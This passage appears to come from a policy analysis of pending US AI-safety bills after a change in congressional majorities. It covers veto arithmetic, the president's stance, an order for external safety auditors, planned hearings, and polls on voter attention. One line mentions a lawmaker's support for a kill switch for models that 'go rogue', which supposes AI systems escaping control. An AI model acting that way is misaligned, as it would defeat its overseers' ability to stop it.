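The bill then goes to Trump, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law without his signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They are very unlikely to get that many for a bill the president actively opposes, so his consent is close to essential.

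In September Trump had called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Hashim suggests Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, AI companies are softening their opposition, and the issue is becoming more important to the public. Hashim more or less admits that this is speculation about Trump's mood.

The administration's actions are firmer evidence. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, and by December it had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors before the month ended. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing. Trump might therefore find MONITOR easier to sign than SAFE. But a president who can pressure companies informally may not want a law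 that specifies when he must do so.

Democrats can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. WilmerHale expected the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Evidence from such hearings could help the bills pass, particularly if it showed that a company had broken its own safety commitments.

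A weaker law could also have passed before January. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The most likely candidates were the earlier FRONTIER Act and a bill that Senators Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating but seemed far from agreeing on.

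### Attention by December

Polls show little sign that Coxon's post made AI a higher priority for voters, even temporarily. In the June poll that let people name any issue, too few named AI for it to get its own category, and the smallest category was 1%. In October's *New York Times*/Siena poll, under 0.5% named it. The questions and pollsters differed, and neither poll could detect a change of a fraction of a point, but they would have shown a large rise. *Newsweek* reported that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that figure measures support for regulation, not how much attention people were paying. Weekly counts of searches and news stories since September would better show whether the public was losing interest.

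Lawmakers' attention to AI had not fallen. Many had written letters and given speeches in September, and by December some had written detailed bills. Members had also formed a bipartisan caucus on AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much technology law, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem fades once people see what a solution would cost. Investors began to see that cost within days of the election, when technology shares fell on fears that Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Voters had not yet faced a comparable cost from the frontier bills, whose costs would at first fall mostly on a few companies.
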